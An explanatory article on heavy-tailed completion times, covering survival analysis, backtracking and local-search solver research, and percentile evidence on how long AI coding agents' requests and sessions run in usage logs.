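# Heavy-tailed completion times in AI agent tasks and what they imply for oversight

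## What is a heavy tail, and what is an agent's completion time?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. It can read files, execute commands, edit code or search the web, and it continues until it produces a final message. Most runs finish within minutes but a few last for hours, so an agent's completion time is better described by a probability distribution than by a single number. The shape of that distribution matters to the people who pay for the runs and to those who supervise them. If it has a heavy tail, very long runs are uncommon but too frequent to ignore, the average is a poor guide to the typical run, and a run that has already lasted a long time will on average last much longer still.

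*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) found heavy-tailed run times in backtracking solvers and showed that restarts could remove the heavy tails. These programs search for the solution to a logical or scheduling problem by making choices and undoing the ones that fail. Agents seem similar because they also try things, fail and try again. Measuring whether their completion times are also heavy-tailed requires agreement on what counts as a run and what counts as heavy.

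### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, so the number of cycles is not fixed in advance. The final message may be a report that the work is done or a question.

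Every prompt contains everything that came before it, so prompts grow as the agent works. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and an agent can make enough tool calls to fill it, sometimes hundreds, before returning to the user. Codex handles this by *compaction*. Past a certain number of tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), it replaces the history with a much smaller stand-in and continues from there.

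*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of this activity, using logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A *step* is one call to the model together with the tool calls it produces. A *request* is one instruction from the user, which may take one step or a great many. A *session* is a series of requests that share one context, so whatever the agent read, wrote and got wrong in earlier requests carries over to later ones.

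In benchmarks, a *task* is a piece of work, such as a software issue to fix, and a *run* is one attempt at it, from start to stop. The full record of a run is its *trajectory*. Researchers can give an agent the same task ten times and compare the lengths of the ten runs. In ordinary use, a run corresponds roughly to a request, and hardly anyone repeats a request ten times from the same starting point.

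### Steps, tokens and minutes

The simplest measure of length is the number of steps, which is also the closest to the counts that solver researchers use. For instance, in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) counted their solver's elementary moves instead of seconds because the count does not depend on hardware or scheduling.

Token count tracks cost more closely than step count does, but it doesn't grow in proportion to steps, because the model re-reads the whole context at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100, almost a hundred times as many. Providers store the history between calls and charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for re-reading it, but re-reading still made up 59.5% of the estimated cost in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. Compaction stops the quadratic growth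 because, once the context reaches its size limit, each further step adds about the same amount of reading.

Wall-clock time includes the time spent generating text, running tools, and waiting for a person. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the person took up 92.3% of session time, so a very long session may be one that somebody left open overnight. Duration can also mislead within a single request. Tool calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but 85% of all tool time, so a slow request may contain very few steps and one slow test suite. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) excludes the waiting by timing each turn from when Claude starts work to when it stops. Anthropic still calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model or subagents working in parallel shorten the turn without changing the work.

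An agent can also stop without succeeding. The solvers that Gomes and colleagues studied would always reach an answer given enough time, so their completion time was the time to a solution. Anthropic stops timing when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Even an agent that finishes can do so early, with a wrong answer.

The "time horizon" often cited in discussions of AI progress is a different measure, and comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against that time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they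 complete. Anthropic gave both kinds of number for Claude Opus 4.5 and warned readers not to compare them. The model had a horizon of nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

### Survival, hazard and four distributions

Let T be the length of a run in steps. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that T exceeds t. In a collection of runs, it is the share still going after t steps. The *hazard rate* h(t) is the chance that a run still going after t steps ends at the next one. In continuous time, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of T. Steps are whole numbers, but Lorenz and Nickerl follow the usual convention of treating run times as continuous so that they can use the tools of survival analysis. The difference doesn't affect anything below.

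The reference point is the **exponential** distribution, or its whole-number counterpart, the geometric, both of which have a constant hazard. If an agent had a 3.4% chance of finishing at every step, whatever had happened before, half its runs would end within 20 steps, about one in 32 would last more than 100, and about one in 10^15 would last more than 1,000.

A **Weibull** distribution has S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k the shape. At k = 1 it is the exponential distribution. When k is below 1, the hazard falls over time in proportion to t^(k−1), so with k = 1/2, a run that has lasted four times as long has half the hazard. In a **lognormal** distribution, the logarithm of T is normally distributed, which happens when T is the product of many independent factors. Its hazard rises at first and then keeps falling.

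A **Pareto** distribution has S(t) = (m/t)^α for every t above a minimum m. Its hazard is α/t, so doubling the length halves the hazard, at any length. This is an exact *power-law tail*, and α is the *tail exponent*. With α = 1.5, about 35% of the runs that reach 100 steps also reach 200, and about 35% of those that reach 1,000 also reach 2,000. For an exponential distribution, this share shrinks towards zero as the lengths grow.

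The table below gives all four distributions the same median, 20 steps. The lognormal has a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale.

| Distribution | Hazard after 100 steps | Hazard after 1,000 steps | Runs longer than 1,000 steps | Mean steps still to go after 100 | Mean steps still to go after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.4% | 3.4% | 1 in 10^15 | 29 | 29 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.8% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 210 | 490 |
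| Lognormal | 1.1% | 0.19% | 0.5% | 190 | 810 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.14% | 200 | 2,000 |

After 100 steps, the last three rows give nearly the same forecast of around 200 more steps, compared with 29 for the exponential. They diverge only later. The Pareto has fewer runs beyond 1,000 steps than the Weibull or the lognormal, but more beyond 10,000, with about 4.5 survivors per 100,000 runs compared with about 1.7 for the lognormal and practically none for the Weibull. Data that stop at a few hundred steps can therefore show quite convincingly that the hazard falls without showing which of these curves it follows.

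### How much longer?

The two right-hand columns show the expected remaining time, E[T − t | T > t], which is the practical difference between these distributions for somebody watching a run. For an exponential distribution, it stays the same however long the run has lasted.

The expected remaining time after t steps is the area under the survival function beyond t, divided by S(t). For a Pareto tail, S(u)/S(t) = (t/u)^α, so the expected remaining time is t/(α − 1), provided that α is above 1. With α = 1.5, a run that has lasted 100 steps has 200 more to go on average, and one that has lasted 1,000 has 2,000 more. Half of the runs that reach step 100 stop within the next 59 steps, but a minority of very long runs raises the mean to 200.

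As α falls towards 1, t/(α − 1) grows without limit. The mean of T is the total area under S(t), and it is infinite when α is 1 or below. If S(t) = 1/t, for example, the stretch from 10 to 100 steps adds 2.3 steps to the mean, and so does every tenfold stretch after it. The variance depends on the area under t·S(t), and the extra factor of t raises the threshold to 2. When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is therefore finite but the variance is infinite.

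Gomes and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a random walk that moves one place left or right at each tick until it returns to its starting point. Half of all walks return within two ticks, but about 1% take more than 5,000. For this walk, α is 0.5, and the expected return time is infinite even though every walk eventually returns.

A power law allows arbitrarily long runs, but every real run has a finite budget. Gomes and colleagues concede the equivalent point for solvers, whose search space is finite, and defend the power law as a good approximation over several orders of magnitude. In practice, if the model has an infinite mean, the sample average keeps jumping as more runs are added, because occasionally a single run is long enough to dominate it.

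The choice of measure can move the exponent as well. Suppose the number of steps has tail exponent α and the tokens read grow as the square of the steps. Reading more than x tokens then means taking more than some multiple of √x steps, and the chance of that falls like x^(−α/2). An exponent of 1.5 in steps becomes 0.75 in tokens, so the same runs have a finite mean length by one measure and an infinite one by the other. (Compaction ends the quadratic growth, so the effect holds only up to the lengths at which agents start to compact.)

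### Two uses of "heavy-tailed"

Authors disagree about which of these distributions count as heavy-tailed. Gomes and colleagues reserve the term for power laws with α below 2. They group the Weibull and the lognormal with the exponential, as standard distributions with exponentially decaying tails and finite moments. All three do have finite moments, but the lognormal and a Weibull with shape below 1 don't have exponentially decaying tails. *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions* (Bladt and Yslas, 2021) sets out formal classes in which such a Weibull has a heavier tail than the exponential, and the formula for the lognormal type also falls more slowly than any exponential.

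*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) uses the wider definition, under which any tail that decays more slowly than an exponential is heavy and power laws are a subclass. *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) lists several conflicting definitions and bases its own on a falling hazard rate. That definition is convenient to use with data, but it fits the lognormal awkwardly because the lognormal's hazard rate rises before it falls.

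From here on, "heavy-tailed" is used in the broad sense that S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential. "Power-law tail" is a narrower and stronger claim. The distinction matters when comparing research on solvers and agents, because Lorenz would count a lognormal fit to agent data as a heavy tail, but Gomes and colleagues would not.

### Pooled runs and unfinished runs

Run lengths vary across repeated runs of one task (*within-task variation*) and from one task to another (*between-task variation*). A pooled sample mixes the two and can look heavy-tailed even when the underlying distribution is not. For example, an agent might have a 10% chance of finishing at each step on half its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. Each task has a constant hazard, but the pooled hazard starts at 5.5% and drops to just over 1% by step 50, because by then almost all the surviving runs belong to the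 hard tasks. It then levels off, so the tail is exponential, but a sample that ended at step 50 would not show this. Real tasks can differ about this much. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The other difficulty is *censoring*, the loss of information about long runs when something stops them before they end by themselves. METR's evaluations have token and time limits, and Gomes and colleagues usually stopped their solvers at a million backtracks. If a run hits a limit of 200 steps, we know only that T is greater than 200. Recording its length as 200, or leaving it out, makes the tail look lighter than it is, so Gomes and colleagues adapted their estimate of α to account for the runs that reached the limit. In everyday use, it is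 often the user who stops a long run. Anthropic attributes 17% of users' interruptions of Claude Code to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive, so the censored runs probably include many that would have ended up in the tail.

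## What did research on backtracking solvers find?

Research on solvers encountered the pooling problem in the mid-1990s. Researchers who tried one solver on large collections of random problems found that a few took enormously longer than the rest, even among problems with so few constraints that they should have been easy. Researchers later found that renaming the variables often made such a problem easy, as Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005) recount in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*. The difficulty came more from the order in which a particular solver worked through the problem than from the problem itself.

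The 2000 study by Gomes and colleagues made some of the solver's choices random and ran it up to 10,000 times on each problem, or *instance*. Any spread in the results for a single instance therefore came from those random choices, and it corresponds to within-task variation in AI agents.

### Searching a Latin square

The main test problem in these experiments was *quasigroup completion*, which means completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol occurs exactly once in each row and each column. A backtracking solver fills one cell at a time with a symbol that isn't already in that cell's row or column. When no symbol fits a cell, the solver undoes its most recent choice and tries the next alternative, going further back once the alternatives run out.

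In a 4-by-4 grid whose top row reads 1, 2, 3, blank, with every other cell empty, the top right corner has to be 4. A solver might start in the cell just below that corner and try a 4 there. This breaks no rule yet, but no symbol can now go in the corner, so the grid cannot be completed. If the solver tries the corner next, it hits the dead end immediately and removes the 4. If it instead works through the lower three rows from left to right, it hits nine separate dead ends before it runs out of alternatives and returns to the 4. The two cases differ only in the order of the choices that follow the wrong 4.

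Practical solvers use heuristics to choose the order. A common one picks the cell with the fewest remaining options, which here would be the corner. On larger grids, many cells tie, and an ordinary solver breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first cell in the list. Gomes and colleagues broke ties at random. When a heuristic rarely produced ties, they treated all options within a set percentage of the top score as equal. The solver still kept track of what it had tried, so it never searched the same part of the tree twice and would always finish eventually.

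### Ten thousand runs on one grid

On an 11-by-11 grid with 30% of its cells filled in advance, half the runs finished with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still running after 100,000. A school timetabling problem showed the same pattern, with 80% of runs finishing within 1,000 backtracks and 5% still unfinished after a million.

The median for the 11-by-11 grid quickly settled at 1. The mean never settled, even after thousands of runs, whereas the mean of samples from a light-tailed gamma distribution soon converged. A power law would explain this. If S(t) = C·t^(−α), the longest of n runs will typically be near the length that one run in n exceeds, which is (Cn)^(1/α). The estimate of α for this grid was 0.47, so with ten times as many runs, the longest is about 140 times as long. When α is below 1, the longest run is comparable in size to all the others combined, so the mean also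 grows, by a factor of about 14, instead of converging, at least until the runs become long enough to exhaust the whole search space.

### Testing for a power law

Taking logarithms of S(t) = C·t^(−α) gives ln S(t) = ln C − α ln t, so a power-law tail is a straight line with slope −α on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. An exponential tail gets steeper and steeper on the same graph. Gomes and colleagues found nearly straight tails for quasigroup completion, timetabling, logistics planning and register allocation (deciding which values a compiled program keeps in the processor's fastest storage).

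The figures for the 11-by-11 grid allow a rough estimate of the slope. The share of unfinished runs fell from about 50% at 1 backtrack to 0.5% at 100,000. That is a drop of two powers of ten over a span of five, so α is about 0.4. For the timetable, the share fell from 20% at 1,000 backtracks to 5% at a million, which gives an α of about 0.2.

A more careful estimate uses every run in the tail. If lengths above some threshold m follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(T/m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. One can average the logarithms and take the reciprocal, which is the standard *Hill estimator*. To allow for the runs that hit the million-backtrack limit, Gomes and colleagues used an adjusted version:

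α̂ = r / [Σ ln(xᵢ/m) + u·ln(M/m)]

where the xᵢ are the lengths of the r completed runs above the threshold, M is the longest of these, and u is the number of unfinished runs. An unfinished run adds to the denominator but not to the numerator.

Suppose the threshold is 100 backtracks, four runs finish after 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 100,000, and a fifth reaches the limit without finishing. Dividing each of the four counts by the threshold and adding the natural logarithms of the results gives 13.8, so leaving out the fifth run gives an estimate of 4/13.8, or 0.29. Including it adds 6.9 to the denominator and lowers the estimate to 0.19.

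The estimates below use roughly the longest 30% of runs in each sample. Satz and Relsat are solvers for *satisfiability* problems, where the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true.

| Instance | Sample size | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Quasigroup, order 11, 30% filled | 9,731 | 0.466 |
| Quasigroup, order 15, 30% filled | 10,000 | 0.319 |
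| Quasigroup, order 15, 40% filled | 10,000 | 0.153 |
| Quasigroup, order 30, 55% filled | 10,000 | 0.392 |
| School timetabling | 10,000 | 0.219 |
| Logistics planning, Satz | 1,442 | 0.360 |
| Logistics planning, Relsat | 1,000 | 0.670 |
| Register allocation | 10,000 | 0.102 |

Every exponent is below 1, so a power law with any of these values has an infinite mean. The standard errors are small, at most 0.017, but they measure only sampling error under the assumption that the tail is a power law, so they are not evidence for that assumption.

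Hoos (1999), in *Heavy-Tailed Behaviour in Randomised Systematic Search Algorithms for SAT?*, doubted that the solvers' run times were truly heavy-tailed. Hoos ran the randomised version of Satz on logistics planning and several other kinds of problem, with limits high enough for every run to finish. The survival curves had flat stretches, where hardly any runs finished, followed by steep drops, instead of the straight line that a power law gives on a log-log plot. The curve for the larger logistics problem had three flat stretches, the longest covering about three orders of magnitude, and then a sharp final drop. Another instance, made by merging two random formulas, followed a power law for about one order of magnitude before falling faster, and did the same when Hoos raised the sample from 250 runs to 10,000. Hoos suspected that the curves in earlier studies covered too small a range of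 run times to show the drop.

This is a serious objection to the exponents for logistics planning. It is weaker against the quasigroup results, because Hoos's experiments did not include quasigroups. Hoos also did not dispute that very long runs were common or that restarts would help with them.

### Barren subtrees

The choices a solver can make form a tree, with one branch for each option at each choice. If a choice is wrong, the subtree below it contains no solution, and the solver has to search all of it before it can correct the mistake. In the 4-by-4 example, the subtree below the misplaced 4 had nine dead ends. A few assumptions about the depth of such subtrees are enough to produce a power law.

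Suppose a run meets a barren subtree of depth at least d with probability q^d, where q is less than 1, and exhausting a subtree of depth d takes b^d backtracks. Deep subtrees are exponentially rare, but they are also exponentially expensive. A run then takes at least t = b^d backtracks with probability q^d. Since d = ln t / ln b,

S(t) = q^(ln t / ln b) = t^(−α), with α = ln(1/q) / ln b.

With q = 1/2 and b = 4, α is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. About one run in 32 has a subtree at least 5 levels deep, which takes at least about 1,000 backtracks, and one in 1,024 has a subtree at least 10 levels deep, which takes at least about a million. Each extra level halves the probability and quadruples the number of backtracks, so it contributes twice as much to the mean as the level before. In general, the mean is infinite whenever q·b is 1 or more. If no subtree can be deeper than 20 levels, the mean is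 finite, but the straight line still continues up to 4^20, or about a trillion backtracks, far beyond the range of the experiments.

In the formula, better early choices lower q and better pruning lowers b. Either change raises α, which makes the tail lighter. Halving b to 2 in the example raises α from 0.5 to 1. The logistics planning results for the two solvers fit this pattern. After a dead end, Relsat identifies the earlier choices that caused it, so that it can jump straight back to them and avoid repeating the combination. Its exponent was 0.67, compared with 0.36 for Satz.

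The power law depends on the exponential cost. If exhausting a subtree took only d² backtracks, the same reasoning would give S(t) = q^√t, a Weibull distribution with shape 1/2. Its tail is still heavy in the broad sense, but all its moments are finite. If the cost grew in proportion to d, the tail would be exponential.

Gomes and colleagues tested this explanation in 2005 by recording the depth and size of the barren subtrees that a simple solver encountered. They used small random problems, with 17 or 20 variables and eight possible values for each, so that every run could finish. On one instance, the frequency of subtrees fell with depth at a rate equivalent to q = 0.54, and each extra level multiplied the work of searching a subtree by b = 4.0. The formula predicts α = 0.439, and the run times gave 0.443. On a second instance, with q = 0.67 and b = 4.8, the prediction was 0.26 and the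 measured value 0.27. The derivation strictly gives only a lower bound on S(t), because it counts one barren subtree per run when there may be several. Still, the matches are close, and the subtree measurements could easily have predicted a different slope. This is probably the best evidence that barren subtrees cause the heavy tail, although it comes from much smaller problems and a much cruder solver than the 2000 results.

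### Critical variables and backdoors

A wrong early choice wastes this much time only if the solver can keep making later choices that don't affect the mistake. Gomes and colleagues explained this with *critical variables*. In many problems, a few variables are hard to set, and once they are right, the rest are fairly easy to set. In a scheduling problem, these might be the few jobs that compete for the same machine. A run is short if the heuristic happens to pick the critical variables first and sets them correctly. If it sets them badly or leaves them until late, the solver can work through an exponential number of settings of the other variables, none of which can succeed.

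Williams, Gomes and Selman formally defined this idea in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*. Modern solvers contain a fast simplification procedure that can solve some problems but not all. A *backdoor* is a set of variables for which some assignment of values leaves a problem that the fast procedure can solve by itself. It is a *strong backdoor* if every assignment leaves a problem that the procedure can settle one way or the other. Because these definitions depend on the procedure, a better procedure can give the same problem a smaller backdoor.

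Researchers looked for backdoors by recording how few variables the solver Satz had to set before simplification found a solution. A logistics problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12, and a quasigroup problem with 1,235 variables had one of 14. A solver given the 12 variables in the logistics problem would have at most 2^12, or 4,096, combinations to check. Without that information, a solver depends on its heuristic, and the amount of search varied widely between runs. On the same logistics problem, Gomes and colleagues found that about 2% of runs needed no more than 200 backtracks, while 70% needed more than 100,000. Very short runs like those 2% are part of the reason restarting can help.

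Williams and colleagues also state a theorem connecting backdoors to heavy tails. Under the theorem, a power-law distribution bounds the run time from below if the backdoor is small enough and the heuristic has a constant chance of picking one of the backdoor's variables. They only outline the proof, which models the heuristic's choices as a self-similar tree. The result gives some theoretical support to the critical-variable explanation, but we can't tell how heavy the tail will be from the measured backdoor sizes alone.

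### A proof for graph colouring

Jia and Moore (2004), in *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, prove that backtracking can take exponentially long on problems that are usually easy. The solver must give each point of a random network one of three colours so that no two linked points match. The network has n points and an average of c links per point, and the solver always picks a point with the fewest colours still available. When c is between 1 and about 3.85, there is a positive chance that it colours the whole network without backtracking. Jia and Moore prove that there is also a positive chance, which does not vanish as the network grows, that it needs more than 2^(βn) backtracks, for some constant β above zero.

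The proof identifies a particular barren subtree. Partway through a run, three points that are all linked to one another may each have only red and green left. A triangle needs three colours, so no colouring of the remaining points can succeed. If the triangle has no links to other uncoloured points, colouring those points never forces the solver to colour the triangle. The solver can therefore colour a large part of the remaining network before it reaches the triangle and fails. It then recolours some of the other points and fails again, and it can repeat this through exponentially many combinations that all fail because of the same triangle.

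From experiments and a heuristic argument, Jia and Moore conjecture that the probability of exactly x backtracks falls like 1/x up to some cut-off, but the theorem does not establish a power law. The conjecture corresponds to a survival function with α = 0, a heavier tail than any in the table above. In the subtree formula, this is the limiting case where q approaches 1 and deep barren subtrees are about as common as shallow ones, which is roughly what their heuristic argument assumes. The probabilities in the theorem cover both the random choice of network and the solver's random choices, so the theorem, unlike the experiments, does not separate variation between instances from variation between runs.

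### Where the heavy tails disappear

In these experiments, Gomes and colleagues found heavy tails on most solvable instances that required substantial search, but never on an unsolvable one. For two unsolvable quasigroup problems, the best fits were a gamma and a normal distribution. To prove that a problem has no solution, a solver has to rule out the entire search tree, so no run can finish after one backtrack.

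Some easy instances also had no heavy tail, and stronger reasoning between choices could remove the tail from others. One method for Latin squares checks after each choice whether the empty cells in every row and column can still all receive different symbols. With this check, the solver completed small grids with almost no search, and the heavy tail disappeared. The tail returned on larger grids. The order-30 instance in the table, which has an exponent of 0.392, was run with this check.

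In the 2005 experiments, Gomes and colleagues varied the difficulty more systematically, starting with instances that ruled out few combinations of values and gradually adding constraints. They ran each instance at least 10,000 times. With few constraints, the survival curves were straight over several orders of magnitude. The tails became exponential as the constraints tightened, and in one family of problems this happened at roughly a third of the highest level of constraint tested. On the most constrained instances, nearly all runs were long and took similar amounts of work. The depths of the barren subtrees also stopped following an exponential distribution on those instances, a change the mechanism requires for the power law to disappear.

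Lightly constrained instances are typically easier, but some runs on them took longer than any on the heavily constrained ones. A wrong choice in a lightly constrained problem can leave the solver searching an enormous subtree, because there are few constraints to prune it. The typical difficulty of a type of problem is therefore a poor predictor of its longest run.

More efficient solvers also had heavy tails over a wider range of constraint levels, extending closer to the point where instances stop being solvable. Together with the Latin square results, this suggests that better reasoning shifts heavy tails towards harder problems without eliminating them. The 2005 experiments did not include solvers that learn from dead ends, but the Relsat results show that such solvers can have heavy tails too.

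### Local search

*Local search* solvers don't backtrack. They start with a complete but usually wrong assignment and change one variable at a time until every constraint holds. They have no subtree to exhaust, so the barren-subtree argument doesn't apply directly, and at first their run times did look different. When Gomes and colleagues ran a local search solver called Walksat on a logistics problem where Satz's run times had been heavy-tailed, the survival curve bent downwards. In 1999, Hoos knew of no heavy-tailed result for local search and had found that its run times usually fit an exponential distribution well.

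Kroc, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Optimal Noise and Runtime Distributions in Local Search*, reported the first power-law tail for local search, on hard random formulas. It appeared when the *noise* setting was low, meaning that the solver made few random moves and mostly took whichever change looked best. A plausible interpretation is that such a solver can stay stuck for a long time around an assignment that is nearly right. The barren-subtree model can't account for this power law, so Kroc and colleagues use a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

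Wörz and Lorenz (2021) found a different kind of long tail, in the average number of steps needed to solve altered versions of the same formula. They altered each formula by adding randomly chosen clauses that already followed from it, which changes the wording of the problem but not its solutions. They made 5,000 versions of each formula, solved each version 100 times and recorded the average number of steps. A lognormal distribution fitted these averages very well. Where it failed in the upper tail, it mostly underestimated how often extremely hard versions occurred. Lorenz and Wörz (2022) extended the study in *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*. They preferred the more flexible Johnson SB distribution, which includes the lognormal as a limiting case, and derived it approximately for one simple local search algorithm.

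Because each data point is an average over 100 runs, these distributions describe how much difficulty varies between equivalent wordings of a problem. They give little information about how much repeated runs on one wording vary, which the quasigroup experiments measured. Lorenz and Wörz also describe a study of clause-learning solvers, the modern descendants of backtracking solvers. It found run-time distributions with several peaks, which mixtures of Weibull distributions fitted well. These distributions are closer to the uneven curves Hoos saw in 1999 than to a single straight line.

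## Do agents' run lengths have heavy tails?

The evidence on agents is mixed. Logs of everyday use contain far more very long sessions and requests than a constant hazard would produce. When researchers give an agent the same benchmark task several times, run lengths vary much less, and in one large corpus of such runs the hazard rises with length instead of falling. Both kinds of record have far fewer runs per task than the solver experiments, which had up to 10,000 runs on a single instance.

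### Sessions and requests in everyday use

The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected had a median of 25 tool calls. One session in ten had at least 176, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. If every tool call had the same chance of being the last, a median of 25 would put the 99th percentile at only 166.

A lognormal is a tougher comparison. On a log scale, its 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median and its 99th is 2.33 above. With a median of 25 and a 90th percentile of 176, the standard deviation is ln(176/25)/1.28, or 1.52, and the predicted 99th percentile is 25 × e^(2.33 × 1.52), or about 864. The observed 99th percentile is two-thirds higher, so sessions have a heavier tail than this lognormal. Their tail is lighter than that of a pure power law, which would have a 99th percentile of about 2,900 if fitted to the same median and 90th percentile.

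Only 43 sessions lie beyond the 99th percentile. If these sessions are independent, the sampling error is roughly 15%, which is too small to explain the gap. But they may not be independent, because the whole dataset comes from 43 developers, and a few of them could account for most of the longest sessions.

The table below repeats the calculation for other measures from the same logs. The exponential prediction uses only the median, and the lognormal prediction also uses the 90th percentile.

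| Measure | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th if exponential | 99th if lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 | 166 | 864 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 | $4 | $166 |
| Tool calls per request | 2 | 30 | 113 | 13 | 273 |
| Response time per request | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 4.2 min | 42 min |
| Model generation time per request | 29 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min | 3.2 min | 20 min |

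Every measure has a much longer tail than the exponential, but only tool calls per session clearly exceed the lognormal. Cost per session and response time match it closely. Tool calls per request fall well short of it. Their median of 2 is a coarse basis for a fit, but a true median anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 would give a lognormal prediction between about 230 and 345, still at least twice the observed 113. More basically, a lognormal can't produce a zero, and over a quarter of requests involve no tool calls. A Weibull distribution with shape 0.52 passes through the 90th and 99th percentiles and implies a median of 3, close to the observed 2. This distribution is heavy-tailed in the broad sense, though it is not a power law.

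Sessions have a heavier tail than requests, probably mainly because some people keep adding requests to the same session. The median session has one request, the 90th percentile is 18 and the 99th is 137. From the 90th to the 99th percentile, requests per session grow 7.6-fold and tool calls per session 8.2-fold, but tool calls per request grow only 3.8-fold. A session with 1,438 tool calls is therefore more likely to be weeks of work on somebody's project than one agent stuck on one problem. Requests are the better unit for a comparison with solvers, because nobody intervenes between a solver's start and its solution.

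Slow commands account for much of the long tail in response times. Between the same two percentiles, the time a request spends running tools grows 15-fold, from 2.3 to 34.4 minutes, while model generation time grows 3.7-fold.

Cost is the most unevenly distributed measure. The mean session costs $9.70, about 16 times the median. The most expensive 1% of sessions each cost $178 or more, so together they account for at least 18% of all spending. On a log-log plot, the survival function for cost has a slope of about −0.9 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, compared with −1.1 for tool calls. Re-reading a growing context would make the slope for cost shallower, but if cost grew with the square of the number of tool calls, the slope would be half that for tool calls, or about −0.55.

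### Larger logs

TraceLab's developers were mostly researchers at one university, and their habits may be unusual. Anthropic has data on millions of interactions with Claude Code, in which each turn corresponds to a request. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If turns had the same median but a constant hazard of ending, the 99.9th percentile would be 7.5 minutes.

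Two percentiles are enough to reject the exponential but not to choose a replacement. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.32, a Weibull with shape 0.56 and a Pareto with α = 1.52 all fit both. A third percentile would help to distinguish them, since they put the 99th at about 16, 22 and 10 minutes. For requests from the developers in TraceLab, the 99th percentile was 43.9 minutes, about the same as the 99.9th percentile for turns across Claude Code as a whole. This suggests that the tail depends heavily on who is using the agent.

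Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. If we assume a Pareto distribution through those two percentiles, α fell from about 1.8 to 1.5. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests two reasons, which have little to do with how an agent searches for a solution: the number of users doubled, and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

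The largest set of logs comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million sessions from one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, the 75th percentile was 163 seconds and the 90th was 392. The mean was 396 seconds, above the 90th percentile.

A lognormal distribution fitted to the median and 90th percentile predicts the 75th percentile almost exactly, at 165 seconds, but its mean is only 174 seconds, compared with an observed mean of about 396. The excess must come from the longest tenth of turns. The other nine-tenths can add at most 131 seconds to the mean, which would require half of all turns to last 63 seconds, a quarter to last 163 and 15% to last 392. The longest tenth must therefore add at least 265 seconds, which means those turns average at least 44 minutes and make up at least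 two-thirds of all turn time. These results are approximate because the published percentiles come from a sampled subset, and some percentiles of whole-number counts are fractions, which suggests averaging.

The evidence for a heavy tail in Copilot turns is much weaker for the number of steps than for duration. TraceLab showed a similar difference. Copilot turns had a mean of 6.6 model calls and a 90th percentile of 15.9. Liu and colleagues give the median as 4.5 in one place and 3 in another. An exponential distribution with a median of 4.5 fits well, with a mean of 6.5 and a 90th percentile of 14.9. With a median of 3, its 90th percentile would be only 10, so the observed tail would be heavier than exponential.

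*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of work on a platform for general-purpose agents. Half of user requests took at most two model calls, 10% took 12 or more and 1% took 39 or more. The same lognormal calculation predicts a 99th percentile of 52, and the exponential predicts 13, so here too the tail for single requests is somewhat lighter than lognormal but much heavier than exponential. Work that started automatically, such as on a schedule, was shorter, with a 99th percentile of 16 calls.

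Their session data allow a better test of the power law. The busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all model calls. They would have made 20% if session lengths were exponentially distributed. The 95th percentile was 76 calls and the 99th was 250, so a Pareto tail through these two points has an exponent of ln 5 / ln(250/76), or 1.35. If this tail continued past 250 calls, sessions longer than that would average about 960 calls.

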